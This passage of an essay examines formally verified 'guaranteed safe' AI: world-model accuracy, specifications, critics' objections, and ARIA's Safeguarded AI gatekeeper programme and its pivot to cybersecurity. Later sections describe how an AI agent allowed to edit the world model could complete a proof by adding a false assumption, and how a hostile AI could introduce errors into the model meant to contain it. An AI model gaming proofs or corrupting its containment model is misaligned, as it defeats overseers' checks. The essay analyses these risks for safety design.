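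Ammann agrees that no model is exact, but replies that a safety proof doesn't need an exact one. A model can correctly predict that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself, just as a range of 4 to 6 m/s² can be correct for a car's brakes. For a virus, Ammann proposes checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check would reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating the whole body.

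Ammann is right that a model need not be exact, and the braking example shows that a rough one can support a useful proof. But the system's real behavior still has to fall within the model's range. The virus check, for instance, covers only cell entry. It would miss another route to harm that Dickson mentions, in which someone uses gene-editing tools to insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, proposes a narrower specification in which a DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences from a list approved by a safety board. The proof would then cover the machine, and the board would have to judge which sequences are safe.

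Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather study the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. The unprotected variable on Ariane 5 suggests that this is a real advantage, but it helps only with assumptions that someone writes down and then checks.

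Part of the dispute is about what "guaranteed" means. Dickson says the proponents believe in failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can allow some probability of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on a zero failure rate. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on Ammann's reply, calls monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee depends on conditions that the monitor checks, although the word "guaranteed" does make those conditions easy to forget.

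Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a given machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests combining tamper-resistant hardware with cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. These could show that an inverter runs the approved firmware with the approved settings, which would have helped with many of the mismatches in NERC's survey, but not that a car's brakes still deliver 4 m/s² of deceleration.

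### From engineered plants to people

Useful bounds are much harder to obtain when the plant includes people who can act freely. Suppose a car that can slow at 4 m/s² passes people standing 2 m from its path. If the model lets them walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s, any of them could be in front of the car within a second. To be sure of stopping by then, the car could never exceed 4 m/s (14 km/h). The model is sound for people who walk, but this speed limit would make the car almost useless in a town, and the model still would not cover someone who runs.

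With a chatbot, it is not even clear what to model. Dickson notes that a user might post an answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, and that a true statement can mislead out of context. Ammann largely concedes this and does not consider the approach promising for chatbots. The approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains, where individual choices matter little or average out.

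Averaging works only if the choices are independent. Suppose a region has 100 data centres of 30 MW, each with a 1% chance of disconnecting after a fault. If they act independently, fewer than one fault in 1,000 disconnects more than 150 MW. If they all use the same protection settings, one fault in 100 could disconnect all 3,000 MW. Grids are easier to model than conversations, but a model of the plant has to include the decisions of owners and manufacturers.

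Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that proofs are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that they are important. This criticism is largely fair. Ammann's best answer is that verified infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile person or AI system could do, even if nobody can verify the AI system itself. That is a good reason to verify a power station's software, but limiting damage in this way is a more modest aim than bounding everything an advanced AI system might do.

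### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on these ideas with £59 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. The original thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within proved limits. AI would help to write the world model, search for proofs and train controllers that are easier to verify. The programme would then demonstrate the method in at least one narrow field. The candidates included balancing electricity grids, where the potential savings are large. Balancing the British grid costs over £3 billion a year, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*.

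Dalrymple wanted fields that are difficult mainly because they have many interacting parts, not because scientists lack understanding or measurements. Power grids only partly meet this condition, since several disturbances involved settings that planners didn't know or rooftop generation that operators couldn't observe. Dalrymple did list updating network models to include new rooftop solar as one possible task.

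Nine UK research teams joined the applications part of the programme, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. One of their projects, SAGEflex, deals with electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries that could adjust their demand to help the grid. PSAL Oxford planned to build test problems and a software platform, then extend the platform to ARIA's gatekeeper method.

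One result is a training method for large numbers of such devices, presented in *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026). Each device has its own neural network, which uses only local measurements and doesn't communicate with the others. The networks are trained to respect the limits of the local grid using a model of three-phase power flow, which, like phasor models, leaves out fast inverter behaviour. The project's other listed result is the data-centre frequency controller mentioned earlier. The project page reports no safety proof for either.

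In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned £18 million award for specialised machine learning. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and that many of the required capabilities would probably arrive without ARIA's money. ARIA probably wouldn't have found a suitable team either. It decided instead to expand its general tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect infrastructure that communicates over the internet.

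ARIA later dropped a planned second call for applications in physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity, but let existing projects finish. The programme had hoped to show a safer way of deploying AI than general chat access. ARIA says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that cybersecurity had the most urgent need for reliable tools. Dalrymple had also said that results come faster in information technology.

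In the May 2026 thesis for *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who now directs the programme, gave as a further reason that timely international agreement on the gatekeeper method had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. The plan is to start with cybersecurity and extend to fields such as energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. The programme ends in late 2027.

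None of these reasons concerns the accuracy of plant models, so the change of course is not evidence that grids were too hard to model. But because of the change, the programme will probably produce less evidence about physical systems than expected from the original thesis.

### Do cheap proofs leave the model as the main obstacle?

AI is making formal proofs easier to produce. In the reply to critics, Ammann noted that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a set of competition-style mathematics problems in formal language, had risen from 26% to 63% within a year. The tools ARIA is now funding should let many AI agents work in parallel on proofs that could be orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones.

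The safety proof for Bohrer's ground vehicle needed 279 manual steps in 2019. If AI agents can do these steps, engineers can prove safety for more detailed models of the physical system, including wheel slip and actuator delays, and can repeat the proofs after every software update. But if a project spends nine months on proofs and three on physical tests, eliminating the proof time would make it at most four times as fast.

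A theorem in pure mathematics also has no plant that can drift from its model, because its definitions fix what it is about. As proofs become easier to produce for physical systems, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, because people will still have to check those carefully.

Bad assumptions can become more dangerous when proofs are easier to produce. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because the proof has to cover every case. This is true when the theorem can't be changed. If the agents may also edit the world model, the easiest way to finish a proof may be to add an assumption, like the one that moved an obstacle out of a reckless car's way, and the checker would accept the result. People therefore need to settle the model and specification before the search for a proof begins,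 or review every later change.

For brakes and inverters, engineers can state fairly easily what counts as safe, so the main obstacle is probably the accuracy of the model. For medical advice or a chatbot, writing the specification may be just as hard as building an accurate model, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Some calculations will also remain too large to carry out, although AI can help by finding certificates that are hard to discover but easy to check.

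### Can AI help to build and test the model?

Dickson expected AI to help much more with proofs than with models. Experts have spent millions of hours on physics and biology without producing the models that strong guarantees would need, so Dickson thought even many AI systems with the ability of human experts might not produce them soon. Progress in automated theorem proving supports the prediction about proofs but is not evidence for or against the one about models.

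Power grids are a better prospect for accurate modelling than human biology, because many errors in grid models come from software and records. An AI agent with access to the manufacturer's code might have found the dip counter in South Australia's turbines before the storm, and engineers could then have included it in the model. Ammann lists the software of power electronics among the programme's possible applications. The remaining difficulty is partly commercial, because manufacturers may keep that code secret.

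In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple also wanted AI to extract physical parameters from spreadsheets, drawings and recordings, and to propose corrections that make the data consistent. This could save grid planners a lot of work. But the files in NERC's survey were often consistent with each other but not with the reported field settings. An agent that only makes records consistent could replace a correct value with a common default. The agent should instead flag the conflict and ask someone to read the setting on site.

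Ammann wants AI to assist human modellers but not replace them, because an unreliable or hostile AI could otherwise introduce errors into the model that is supposed to contain it. The AI could search for surprising consequences of the model and show them to an expert. It could also propose the experiments most likely to prove the model wrong. For an inverter, one such experiment might be six voltage dips in two minutes, which a laboratory can apply to a single unit without endangering the grid.
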